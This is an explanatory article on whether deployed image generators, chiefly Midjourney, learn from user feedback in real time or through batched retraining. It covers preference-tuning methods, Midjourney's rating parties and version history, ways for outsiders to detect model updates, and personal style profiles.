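# Whether deployed image generators learn from users in real time or through batched retraining

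## What would it mean for an image generator to update online?

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Its behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, the generator weights, and a company normally uses the same weights for all its users. Users click, rate, download or delete the pictures, or ask for another try. People often assume that the generator learns from these reactions as it runs, the way a video site's suggestions shift after an evening's viewing, but whether it does depends on where the company sends the reactions.

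### Where one click can go

Suppose a user types a prompt, gets a grid of four images and clicks the second to enlarge it. The click can end up in any of seven places.

| Where the click goes | Whose images change | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: the service keeps no record | Nobody's | Never |
| A log of prompts, images and choices | Nobody's, until someone trains on the log | Possibly never |
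| A personal profile: a stored description of one user's taste that steers the generator | That user's | As early as the next request |
| A selector: a ranking system that decides which finished images each person sees | The generator makes the same images as before, but everyone behind the selector sees a different choice of them | At the selector's next update |
| A reward model: a model that predicts how much people will like or click an image | Nobody's, until the company uses it to tune or filter a generator | At the next tuning run |
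| A prompt model: a language model that writes the instructions an image model carries out | Those of everyone whose requests pass through it | When a new version of the prompt model goes live |
| The generator weights | Every user's | When the company starts serving the new weights |

One click can affect several parts of the system in turn. Midjourney, for instance, asks users to rate images, and a rating must be recorded before anyone can train on it. Feedback typically goes into a log and is then used to train a reward model, which is used to update the generator's weights, with a delay at each stage.

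A user whose pictures have moved closer to her taste over a month cannot tell from the pictures whether the service keeps a profile of her, a selector now hides images she would have disliked, or the generator has changed for everyone. Only a change in the generator's weights counts as the image model itself learning from its users.

The click also carries less information than it seems to. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) bases its quality measures on explicit models of how people browse a grid, and counts the arrangement and diversity of the set as well as the relevance of each picture. On that view, a user who clicks the second of four images is responding to all four in a particular layout, and might not have chosen the same image if the other three had been different.

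### How a preference reaches the weights

Developers train an image model in two broad stages. Pretraining uses pictures and captions from the web in very large numbers. In flow matching, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, call the dominant method in current image generation, the training program blends a real image with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture and the caption and predicts the difference between the noise and the image. The program then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error, which doesn't measure whether people like the images. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, forty by default in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

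Liking comes in at the second stage, preference tuning. Its raw material is preference data: records of which image people chose, rated higher, clicked or kept. The usual way of turning such records into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every image a number r for the prompt c and ties the numbers to choices:

P(a person prefers A to B, given c) = σ(r(c, A) − r(c, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

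If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Engineers fit a reward model by adjusting its weights until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. They can treat a click on one of four images as three comparisons in which the user preferred the clicked image.

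Reward-based reinforcement learning then has the generator produce images, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the generator's weights to favour high-scoring images, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the generator directly on the pairs, so that it becomes more likely than a frozen copy of the original to produce the winners and less likely to produce the losers. The penalty, which is also built into DPO's formula, is meant to limit over-optimisation, which means raising a measured score until the quality it stands for stops improving or falls.

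In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on a fixed set of 851,293 image pairs, covering 58,960 prompts. Users of a web application called Pick-a-Pic had supplied the pairs by choosing between images. The images came from an earlier test version of one of the models and a modified version of the other, so users' choices altered models that had not made the images they saw. In the main test, raters preferred the tuned version of the larger model, SDXL, to the untuned one 70% of the time. Wallace and colleagues add that the most common shared preference was for energetic and dramatic imagery, and that some people may prefer quieter scenes. Those people also get more dramatic images, because everyone uses the same weights.

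### The update interval

The update interval is the time between successive changes to a deployed model's weights. Live updating means changing those weights from user feedback continuously or within hours, with no separate release. Batched retraining means collecting feedback over a period, training on it offline and then releasing a new version.

Real-time learning and batched retraining are two ends of one scale, which measures how much feedback is collected before each update. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the real-time extreme, which it calls the sequential online setting, where the model changes after every comparison. The paper's own method instead collects a large batch before each update, because updating a large language model takes a lot of computation.

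The best-documented fast systems write computer code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, gets a new version as often as every five hours. A service that retrained overnight would update somewhat less often. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated a chat model and its reward model roughly once a week, using feedback from paid crowdworkers rather than the public. A company that changes its weights only when it launches a new named version goes months or longer between updates. Someone who downloads the weights and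 runs them at home has the same model until they replace the file.

Even Composer learns in batches. In each cycle, the company gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, computes new weights, tests them and only then deploys them. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is too noisy to show progress without large batches. This differs from an annual release only in how long the company waits between updates and how much testing it can do in that time.

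The interval between updates is also different from the age of the feedback used in them. A company could ship new weights every Monday that were trained on clicks from two years ago, or on no user feedback at all. A short interval is evidence of live updating only if the updates use recent user feedback.

### Three meanings of "online"

Research papers use "online" for procedures that involve no public service, and sometimes no people. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual distinction for language models, in which offline training has only preferences collected beforehand, while online training can gather more during training. Usage varies even for language models. Bai and colleagues warn that their "online" departs from the conventional sense because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one.

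Papers on image models often use "online" to mean on-policy training, in which a generator learns from images it has just made with its current weights. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) applied "online reinforcement learning" to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their loop draws a batch of prompts, generates images, scores them, adjusts the weights and starts again. The scores come from ImageReward, a reward model that other researchers had already trained on human assessments, so people give no feedback while the loop runs. Fan and colleagues contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, where the generator learns from a fixed set of images that the original model made before tuning began.

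*Flow-GRPO* puts "online RL" in its title and works in much the same way. For each prompt the model makes a group of images, and the training rule compares every image with its siblings:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Some of the scorers in these experiments did not measure taste. In one task, an object detector counted things in the picture, and the reward was 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested, so a picture of three apples earned 0.75 when the prompt asked for four. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%. Another scorer, PickScore, is a reward model already trained on choices from Pick-a-Pic, and it also stayed fixed throughout the experiments.

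By October 2026 the training loop was standard enough that *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presented it in generic form, as a cycle of sampling, scoring and updating with no step involving a user. *OP-GRPO* (2026) calls the ordinary version "on-policy GRPO", which is the better name. The weights change repeatedly during such a run, but customers of a deployed service would get only the finished model, once the company released it.

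A third usage of "online" does involve human feedback during training. *Human-Feedback Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Online Diffusion Model Finetuning* (Hiranaka, Chen et al., 2024) describes HERO, a method that uses "online human feedback" from one evaluator per training session. In each round, Stable Diffusion makes 64 or 128 images for a single prompt, such as "photo of one blue rose in a vase". The evaluator marks each image good or bad and picks the best, and the program adjusts the weights before the next round. A session takes 512 labels over eight rounds, or 1,152 over nine for the harder task of drawing a normal hand. The success rate on the blue rose prompt went from 35% to 81%. In another test, two evaluators trained separate models on a prompt about mountains, one preferring green scenery and the other snow, and their preferences carried over to a related prompt about a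 hiker.

HERO comes close to the popular idea of a generator that learns while someone uses it, and it shows that a few hundred labels can change a model's output on a narrow task. But its labels come from recruited evaluators with a quota of images to mark, and the experiment leaves out the conditions of a public service, such as millions of prompts, users who disagree, and weights shared among strangers. DPOK and Flow-GRPO are further from the popular idea, and none of the three papers describes a public service that learns from its traffic.

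### What a click measures

How often a company trains a model is a separate question from what it trains on. Engagement is the measurable part of what people do with a service. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) divides it into short-term engagement, which includes clicks and time spent on a page, and long-term engagement, which includes the gap between visits and repeated use. For a single image, the most convenient measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the service showed the image. CTR data is available within seconds, while return visits take days or weeks to observe and are hard to attribute to one image.

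Raters give a considered judgement of quality by answering specific questions. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) defines relevance and beauty separately in its rater instructions, and tells raters to rank an image low if, for example, the prompt asks for a cat dressed as Napoleon and no cat appears. Wallace and colleagues asked raters which image they preferred given the prompt, which looked better, and which fitted the text better, then took the majority of five answers. A click combines all these judgements into one signal and mixes in motives that have little to do with quality, such as enlarging an image to see what is wrong with the hands.

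*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how even a well-meaning company can misread what users want from their behavior. For example, if a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips without quite meaning to, a host who infers that the guest wants more will refill the bowl, and may make things worse. In the paper's mathematical model, each user has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which decides only when the impulsive self isn't drawn to the item. Longer sessions would mean happier users if there were no impulsive self, but because there is one, a change that lengthens sessions can leave people better or worse off depending on the content, and session length alone does not reveal which. The model is theoretical, not a measurement of any platform, and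 it concerns streams of posts and videos more than image tools.

Measurements of images support the same conclusion. In *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025) compared common reward models' scores for companies' pictures on Twitter with the likes the pictures received, adjusted for each account. PickScore and a similar model, both trained on the choices of people making images, correlated with likes at only about 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Context explains part of the gap, since likes also depend on who posts and when. But a model that Khurana and colleagues trained on likes still reached 0.45 without the company or date as input (0.62 with them), so context cannot explain all of it. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) found that likes on CivitAI, a site where people share AI-made images, were more closely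 related to subject matter, especially feminine subjects, than to originality. Tuning a generator on viewers' likes would therefore probably change its images in different ways than tuning it on creators' choices.

A company can train on clicks once a year, or on careful ratings every few hours. One question is what the operators of public image generators change in response to users, and how often. Another is which dangers of optimising for engagement come from updating the weights frequently, since a single round of training on preference data may be enough to cause over-optimisation. Developers disclose little, so for both questions it matters whether an answer rests on a company's statement or an outsider's inference, and on some points there is neither.

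## How do the makers of image generators say they use feedback?

Midjourney has left the fullest public record of a company asking people to judge images and then changing its generator. Subscribers use the generator on the company's website or through Discord, a chat service. Before releasing its V5, V7 and V8 models, Midjourney asked users to compare images in what it calls rating parties. On 13 March 2023, one user posted favourites from the V5 party and urged other subscribers to rate images and "make this thing even better" (Buntworthy, 2023). V5 came out two days later, according to *Midjourney 5.1* (Willison, 2023).

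### What the raters saw

The V7 party had three rounds and the V8 party had four. The rounds differed only in their images and purpose. In each one, the site showed raters two images made from random community prompts, and they picked the one they found more beautiful or skipped the pair.

In *V7 Rating Party!*, Midjourney warned raters that the images were plain, boring or bad, and said this would help its system learn what new things the community wanted. It called labelling "junk" a very important part of the process. This is probably because a reward model trained only on comparisons of attractive pictures would have little basis for scoring a failed one, though Midjourney didn't say whether it trains a reward model.

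Midjourney said in its *V7 Rating Party* post for round 2 that it was moving from learning what is "bad" to learning what is "good". Round 3 paired strongly different styles to calibrate personalisation, the system that adapts images to one user's taste. Midjourney also asked raters to fill in a demographic survey, which it said helps balance the default look across the types of people in its community. If one group casts most of the votes, its taste can become everyone's default, and Midjourney didn't explain how the survey corrects for this.

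The V8 party went through the same stages, from bad images to good ones to personal taste, but added a round on written text. In *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, Midjourney collected votes for one day on prompts that ask for text in the image, to see whether it could tune V8's typography before release. It still asked raters which image was more beautiful, so the votes reflected spelling only to the extent that people find misspelt words ugly. For example, an attractive poster with a wrong letter could beat a dull one spelt correctly.

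| Collection | When | Images shown | Purpose Midjourney gave | Not disclosed in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V7, rounds 1 to 3 | Before 3 April 2025 | Plain or bad images at first; contrasting styles in round 3 | Learn what is bad, then what is good, then calibrate personalisation | Number of votes; how the survey affects the default look |
| Old versions | Between V7's release and 17 June 2025 | Images from every Midjourney version | Bring "old MJ magic" into new models, or create style modes | What Midjourney would decide by |
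| V8, round 1 | February 2026 | Plain or bad images | Learn what new things the community wants | Whether votes train a reward model or the generator directly |
| V8, round 2 | 17 February 2026 | Images for prompts that ask for text | Tune typography before release | How many votes one day would yield |
| V8, round 3 | February 2026 | Images not representative of V8 | Learn what is good | How Midjourney chose the images |
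| V8, final round | From 20 February 2026 | Strongly different styles | Calibrate personalisation for V8 | Whether the votes also change the shared weights |
| High-resolution ranking | Before V8.2, in 2026 | "Raw" images at full 2K resolution | Tune V8.1 and V8.2 for high resolution | How the votes enter the tuning |

The remaining V8 rounds appear in Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* (round 1), *V8 Rating Party* (round 3) and *V8 Rating Party* (the final round). A company can also use preference data to bring back qualities that people liked in older models, as Midjourney's *Rank images from all time!* shows. The company acknowledged there that many people remained "enchanted" by earlier models, for example by the colours of V3 and the textures of V5. It said it hoped to use the votes, but left open whether they would alter a model or only add an optional style.

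### How long a vote takes to reach a release

The exact dates of the V8 rounds come from sources outside Midjourney. CometAPI's *What is Midjourney V8*, a vendor's article, dates the text round to 17 February 2026, and 阿真, in *Midjourney V8史诗级更新!40组对比图超大杯实测!*, also places it in February. The only source for the final round's date is an unsigned news item, *Midjourney V8 Entering Final Testing Phase, Release Imminent* (2026), which reports that the round started on 20 February and that David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, expected V8 before the end of the month. V8 reached the public as an alpha, an early test version, on 17 March, according to Midjourney's *Version* page. If CometAPI's date is right, that was four weeks after the text round.

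Some votes were probably much more recent than that. Midjourney said the final round would run "all the way until final release", so people may have been voting on the last day. But the company wanted those votes for personalisation, which it can adjust without changing the generator's weights. The four weeks between the text round and the alpha are therefore a better guide to how long Midjourney takes to train the shared model on a batch of votes, though the company hasn't confirmed that it used the votes from the text round.

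In *V8 Alpha*, Midjourney began asking for a different kind of feedback. It told testers that the best way to help improve V8 was to open their own images and click "I like this image" or "I don't like this image" on as many as possible. These ratings apply to what the released model makes from a user's own prompt, whereas the earlier rating parties used images that Midjourney described as unrepresentative. The announcement also promised a ranking session on what the company should build next. Such votes guide the staff's priorities and need not enter a training run.

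V8.1 followed on 14 April, 28 days after the alpha, according to Midjourney documentation quoted in Crosley's *Midjourney 8.2 Guide*. *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (Crosley, 2026) describes its look as pulled back toward V7, with less of V8.0's heavy polish. When V8.1 became the default in June, Midjourney said the change came "after your testing and feedback". In four weeks, Midjourney could have trained on the likes and dislikes from the alpha, or staff could have read complaints on Discord and adjusted the default style themselves. Midjourney hasn't said which it did.

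Midjourney was more direct about V8.2. Its *High-res rating* said that no earlier ranking had used images at full 2K resolution and that the new votes would "help tune the model". *V8.1 Updates* told users that their rating data was continuing to help the company improve quality for V8.2, and *Version 8.2* then thanked them for rating images "to make this possible". These three statements are the clearest public evidence that users' votes affect a Midjourney release. They describe people rating images while one version is in service to improve a later version, which fits batched retraining, but they don't give the training method or the number of training runs.

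| Version | Release date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| V6 | 20 December 2023 | – |
| V6.1 | 30 July 2024 | 223 |
| V7 | 3 April 2025 | 247 |
| V8.0 alpha | 17 March 2026 | 348 |
| V8.1 | 14 April 2026 | 28 |
| V8.2 | 24 July 2026, as the default | 101 |

The gaps between Midjourney's versions have varied widely since the start. V5.1 came about seven weeks after V5, and V5.2 followed in June 2023, according to Midjourney's *Legacy Features* page. In Niji, the anime series that Midjourney develops with the company Spellbrush, Niji 7 came out on 9 January 2026 and Niji 8 on 24 November, the date on niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026). Midjourney also changes models without renumbering them, so a model can change during a long gap between versions.

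### Changes under the same version name

In its *V8.1 Updates* post, Midjourney announced that it had improved V8.1's sharpness and image quality. The model kept the same name, so a user who specified V8.1 before and after the announcement could get different pictures. Anyone who counted only numbered releases would overestimate the time between updates.

Midjourney's post doesn't show that it retrained V8.1 on votes. In the post, Midjourney connected the rating data with V8.2 and said the improvement was most noticeable with style references and moodboards, which steer an image with example pictures. That pattern could equally come from new weights or from a repair to the code that feeds the example pictures into the model.

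Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model* reported that Midjourney promised updates every week or two for the two months after V7's launch. V7 lacked several features at the time, including its own upscaling and editing, and relied on V6 for them. Some of the promised updates may have added these features without changing the model's weights.

The fastest change on record was to Midjourney's V8.2 edit model, which alters existing pictures according to written instructions. When Midjourney opened it to everyone on 27 August 2026, it asked people to click a sad-face button on images that didn't work well or send in the job's identifier, and it promised many quick updates. gen-ai.news' *Edit Image Quality Update* (2026) reported one on 28 August, which addressed quality problems that users had met in the previous 24 hours. Crosley dates it to the 29th, a difference that time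 zones could explain.

When a company changes its product in response to users within a day of launch, an engineer's repair is a simpler explanation than live updating of the model. If a hundred users flag blurry edits, an engineer can find the faulty setting and correct it within an hour, with no reward model and no new weights. gen-ai.news described the update as a quality fix and encouraged users to keep sending feedback, and nothing in its account indicates that the sad-face clicks served as training data.

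### Clicks, and what Midjourney keeps to itself

In 2023 Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, guessed that Midjourney used clicks on its upscale button as a reward signal. The idea was plausible, since a user who enlarged one of four images had compared them without being asked to. Midjourney has since confirmed that it uses votes from people who know they are rating images, but it didn't confirm Fan's guess in its announcements of the V7 and V8 models.

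The signal has also become harder to collect in its original form because Midjourney lists no upscaler for V8.1, which can produce 2K images directly. Users can still press "Run as HD" to remake a standard image at the higher resolution, and that click would provide similar information if Midjourney kept it for training.

Midjourney also asks people to compare images to set up a personal profile. Engadget reported that V7's first testers had to rank at least 200 pairs before they could use the model, which would give Midjourney a large stock of preference data from the people who use its product. Midjourney told them that the rankings teach the system their own taste, so it is again unclear whether the company also pools the rankings to train the weights that everyone shares.

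*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 items of information a company makes public. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the Index's team wrote the other six from what it could find. The average score was 40.69, and IBM's was the highest at 95. Midjourney received 14, and some of its points were for items that didn't apply to it. For example, it earned the point for the numerical precision of the model it serves through outside channels because it has no public programming interface (API) and doesn't release its weights.

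Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gives Midjourney zero on two questions about product data: which of its products supply the most usage data for training, and how it tells users about this. The entry for both is "No information provided", so the zeros don't show that Midjourney keeps usage data out of training. Under another heading, the same report quotes Midjourney thanking people for the V7 rating party, but an invitation to rate images evidently didn't count as an explanation of where the training data comes from.

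Stanford CRFM also gave Midjourney no points for describing the stages of training or their aims, which is where a company would report how many rounds of preference tuning it runs. Midjourney did get points for publishing a change log and for disclosing where people use its model and that it stores usage data from those channels. So a log of prompts and images exists, but what happens to it next is undisclosed. According to the scorecard, it is also unclear how quickly a user's deletion request reaches the model. Under batched retraining, data that has already shaped the weights would keep affecting everyone's images at least until the next version.

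Stanford's team finalised these scores between September and December 2025, when V7 was Midjourney's current model. Midjourney's later statements about ratings and V8.2 would partly explain where its data comes from, without giving the amount of data or the training method that uses it.

### Releases that don't identify their data

OpenAI also releases its image models as named versions. On 16 December 2025, it released one to all ChatGPT and API users, with more precise editing and generation up to four times faster (Fortune, *OpenAI releases new image model*, 2025). The version released on 8 September 2026 follows instructions better over several turns and keeps the subjects of reference photos more recognisable (Willison, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026).

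Outsiders can't tell from a list of improvements how a developer uses feedback. Better instruction-following, for example, could come from users' ratings, paid annotators, automatic tests such as the object counter in *Flow-GRPO*, or better captions in pretraining. To classify a developer's practice, outsiders need the developer to name the source of its preference data.

Midjourney did not say in any of the announcements described above that votes change the generator while people are using it, and OpenAI presented both of its models as new releases. This is weak evidence against live updating, because companies that disclose so little could also leave out a retraining schedule. Still, the belief that Midjourney's generator learns in real time goes beyond what the company has said.

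### How an outsider could check

The most direct test is to repeat a prompt with a fixed seed, the number that determines the random noise an image starts from. If the weights, prompt, settings and noise stay the same, the picture should too. A tester would save a set of prompts and seeds, generate the images every day for some weeks, and measure how much each new image differs from the first. That difference should drift steadily if the model is retrained frequently, and stay flat for long stretches with sudden jumps if new versions are released only occasionally.

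Images made from the same prompt and seed may not match exactly, even when nothing has changed. Midjourney describes images with the same seed on V8.1 as "99% identical". A tester would have to run each prompt several times in one sitting to see how much the results vary, then count only larger differences on later days as signs of an update. The tester would miss any update whose effects were smaller than this normal variation.

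The test can also miss a change that affects only some subjects. Suppose an update visibly alters the images for a share p of all prompts, and the tester uses n prompts chosen at random. Then

chance of missing the update = (1 − p)^n

If the output changes for 5% of prompts, a tester who tries 20 prompts has a 36% chance of seeing no change, and one who tries 100 has a chance of under 1%. The larger test would be tedious on Midjourney, which prohibits automated use, so the tester would have to enter every prompt by hand.

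False alarms are at least as likely. During a server move, Midjourney temporarily made standard resolution the default for V8.1, which would have changed the output of anyone who hadn't set the resolution explicitly. Personalisation was on by default in V7, so a tester who kept rating images could have changed the results without knowing it. According to Crosley, V8.1 also shortens prompts that exceed a length limit, and a change in how it shortens them would change the picture. In October 2026 Midjourney began testing a "Thinking Mode", in which the system looks at a finished image, finds where it differs from the prompt and generates another. This can look like learning to a user, although the second attempt needs no change in the weights. A careful tester would keep every setting the same, switch personalisation off and use short prompts.

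A clear jump in the results would show that something in the service had changed on a certain date, but only the company could say whether users' feedback was the cause. Midjourney's sharper V8.1 images, for example, would have produced such a jump.

Where a company offers an API, a tester can also compare the outputs of models with different names. Some developers give each fixed copy of a model, called a snapshot, a dated name and use a second name for the newest copy. Stanford CRFM illustrates good practice with an invented pair, "ModelName-11-01-2024" and "ModelName-latest". Sending the same requests to both would show when the newest model starts to differ from the fixed one, provided the company leaves the dated copy unchanged. The method doesn't work for Midjourney, which has no public API, and it would be weaker with the two names that Willison lists for ChatGPT Images 2.5, gpt-image-2.5-sunburst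 and gpt-image-2.5-flare. Those names have a version number but no date, so OpenAI could update either model and keep its name.

Labels can also be wrong. In March 2026, Adobe launched an API for enlarging images that accepted the model name "creative_upsampler_v1". It later replaced the name with "precise_upsampler_v1" and explained that the model had always been the precise one. Someone who tracked only the labels would have recorded a new model when the old one was still running. A company could also change the model without changing its label, and a check of names alone would miss that.

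Open weights allow the firmest test, since anyone can download them. Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, the maker of the FLUX models, have both released weights for some of their image generators. A tester can compute a checksum, a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with the checksum of a later download. If the two match, the file hasn't changed. A different checksum doesn't prove that the weights changed, because saving the same numbers in another format also changes it. This comparison covers only the public file, and the developer's own website may be running other weights. To test the website, someone would have to generate images from both the file and the website with the same prompt, seed and settings, which is possible only if the developer reveals all the settings it uses.

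## Is a personal style profile a form of live learning?

Users see their feedback take effect soonest through a personal profile. A Midjourney subscriber who ranks a few dozen pairs of images can switch on a profile and get different pictures from the same prompt. This isn't live updating, because the profile appears to steer the generator without changing its shared weights. Midjourney hasn't explained how the steering works, so this is an inference from how the feature behaves.

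### From rankings to a code

Most prompts leave many details open. "A cat in a field of poppies" doesn't specify the light, the breed or whether to make a photograph or a painting. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, Midjourney's algorithms had filled these gaps in ways that generally reflected the combined preferences and biases of its community. The company introduced personalisation in June 2024 to fill more of them according to one user's taste.

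To build a profile, a user picks favourites from pairs of images on Midjourney's website. In the first version, "likes" on the site's Explore page also counted. She then adds "--p" to a prompt, or switches personalisation on for all her prompts, and Midjourney attaches a short code that stands for her profile. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, anyone with another user's code can add it to a prompt to borrow that person's style. The stylize setting, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and defaults to 100, controls how strongly the profile affects the image.

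The first version required at least 200 ratings or likes. In late 2024, Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* lowered the minimum to 40 and said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200. It added that users would still notice an improvement at 2,000, but in practice shouldn't need 10,000 any more. The same update let people keep several profiles, such as for different projects, and added moodboards, which don't require ranking. The user collects images she likes from her own files or Midjourney's gallery, and the generator takes its style from them.

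A profile changes when its owner updates it. According to Midjourney's *Moodboards*, adding or removing images produces a new code that identifies that version of the board. Older codes keep working, even after the user deletes the board. Ratings work similarly on Niji. According to niji・journey's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), a user's code changes as they rate more images, and the codes give access to different versions of their style.

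Profiles also outlast the models they were made for. Midjourney called V8 an entirely new model, yet the alpha accepted profiles and moodboards from V7. The company was still working on V8's default look and encouraged testers to rely on their profiles and turn stylize up to 1,000. With V8.2, Midjourney said personalisation would "understand" users' tastes much better, especially for people with many ratings. *V8.1 Community Release Notes*, which users wrote, advises people to compare V8.1 and V8.2 side by side because existing moodboards may behave differently in V8.2. So a user's pictures can change after a release even if she hasn't rated anything for months.

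### What the profile does to the model

Midjourney's posts and help pages describe ratings, codes and a strength setting, and don't mention separate weights for each user. Journalists often describe the feature as if each user got their own model, a reading that Midjourney's own talk of "model personalization" encourages. The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support* says that users can "customize their AI models", and Tom's Guide's *I just tried Midjourney's new 'Personalize' feature* refers to training up "your personalization model". *Midjourney style profiles as memory*, from the investment-research site Sacra, goes furthest, saying that profiles "subtly train private sub-models". It also dates the feature to V6.1, which came out at least a month after personalisation.

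Two mechanisms would fit what users see. Midjourney could turn the ratings into a list of numbers that summarises a person's taste, and feed that list to the generator along with the prompt. Or it could come close to giving each profile a private sub-model by training a small set of extra weights, such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and loading them on top of the shared weights for that user's requests.

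Midjourney's profiles seem more likely to be inputs to the model than sets of extra trained weights. Every change to a moodboard yields a new code, and users can combine several boards and profiles in one prompt. Both features are easier to offer if each version doesn't need its own training run. Profiles also kept working when Midjourney moved from V7 to V8, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Extra weights trained for one model don't generally fit a new one, but Midjourney could have trained new ones from the ratings it had stored.

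A request without a code bypasses the profile under either mechanism, so a user who suspects that the model itself has learned her taste can test this by repeating a prompt with personalisation switched off. If the resemblance to her taste disappears, it came from the profile.

### How a fixed generator can respond to likes

A published method called FABRIC shows in detail how a generator can respond to feedback without any training. It works through the self-attention layers of the network, which relate each part of an unfinished picture to all the other parts. For each part, a layer computes a query (what this part is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). It then calculates

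output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Here Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into shares that add up to one, so each part receives a blend of values, mostly from the parts it matches best.

*FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) extends the list of keys and values. When a user likes an image, the program adds noise to it until it is as noisy as the picture being generated, runs it through the same network and saves the resulting keys and values. It then appends them to those of the new picture, so the network can use the liked image as if it were part of that picture.

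FABRIC handles disliked images with a feature that image generators already have. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then moves the picture towards the first and away from the second. FABRIC adds the liked images to the prediction with the prompt and the disliked images to the one without, so the picture moves towards the likes and away from the dislikes. The model's weights don't change. Computing time roughly doubles because the reference images also have to go through the network.

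Von Rütte and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts, with three rounds of four images for each. A reward model stood in for the user, marking the highest-scoring image in each round as liked and the lowest-scoring as disliked. They also had the same generator make new batches without feedback, to account for the chance of getting a better image just by making more. From the second round on, FABRIC's best, average and worst images all scored higher on PickScore than those of the comparison models. It also beat a version of the generator that other researchers had trained on human preferences.

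That experiment assumed that everyone has the same taste. In a second one, the target was a picture from a site where people post their favourite generations, and the simulated user liked whichever image came closest to it. FABRIC again moved towards the target, and did better with likes and dislikes together than with likes alone. Both experiments used simulated feedback, so the results show that the method can follow a consistent signal, which real users may not provide.

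Variety suffered badly. Von Rütte and colleagues measured it within each batch as

diversity = 1 − average similarity between the images in the batch

and it fell drastically as soon as they introduced any feedback. After a handful of rounds, the output often collapsed to near-uniformity, with every image close to the ones already liked. The likes come from the generator's own output, so each round selects from a range that the previous round has already narrowed, and the method struggles to reach anything outside what the prompt would have produced in the first place. Randomly deleting 30% of the words in the prompt brought back much of the variety, but the images were worse overall.

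So a system can narrow what it shows someone within three rounds without changing its weights. The user can undo this narrowing by clearing the list of likes, which wouldn't work if training had built the preference into the weights.

### Adapting the words instead

Google researchers built an agent called PASTA that changes the prompt without changing the image model. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a session of five turns. The user types a short prompt, and the system shows 16 images in four columns, with each column made from a different expansion of that prompt. The user picks the best column without seeing the expanded prompts, and the agent uses that choice to write the next four expansions.

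A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, drafts 25 possible expansions in five categories, such as rephrasing the prompt or adding detail. For each one, a smaller model estimates how satisfied the user will be at the end of the session if she sees it. The system shows the four with the highest estimates, taking no more than one from each category. This limit keeps the columns different, which helps the agent find out what the user likes and guards against the kind of collapse seen in FABRIC.

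To train the agent, Nabati and colleagues collected more than 7,000 sessions from about 100 paid raters. They then built a user model that sorts people into types with different tastes and predicts their choices. Its accuracy improved as they allowed more types and levelled off at around 16. The model predicted raters' choices about 70% of the time, and the researchers used it to simulate another 30,000 sessions.

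| Training data for the agent | Result with human raters, compared with untrained Gemini |
|---|---|
| Simulated sessions only | Slightly worse |
| Real sessions only | Better |
| Both | Best |

When raters compared the final images directly, PASTA trained on both kinds of data showed an 85% relative improvement over untrained Gemini. If that figure is a ratio of wins, about 65 raters in 100 preferred PASTA. The advantage shrank to 20%, or roughly 55 in 100 on the same reading, when the researchers replaced the image model, Stable Diffusion XL, with Flux without retraining the agent.

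PASTA learned to interpret people's choices from a fixed collection of earlier sessions. During a new session, it only keeps a record of what the user picks. The agent's weights don't change, though to the user it would seem to be learning.

### How much a profile can know

Predicting one person's taste is hard. Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, sorted the choices in the Pick-a-Pic collection by user and trained a model to predict which of two images a given person had preferred, using eight examples from that person's history. The model was right 61.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PickScore, which uses no information about the individual, was right 57.72% of the time, so the personal history added about four percentage points. ViPer, an earlier model of personal taste, scored lower than PickScore, at 55.15%.

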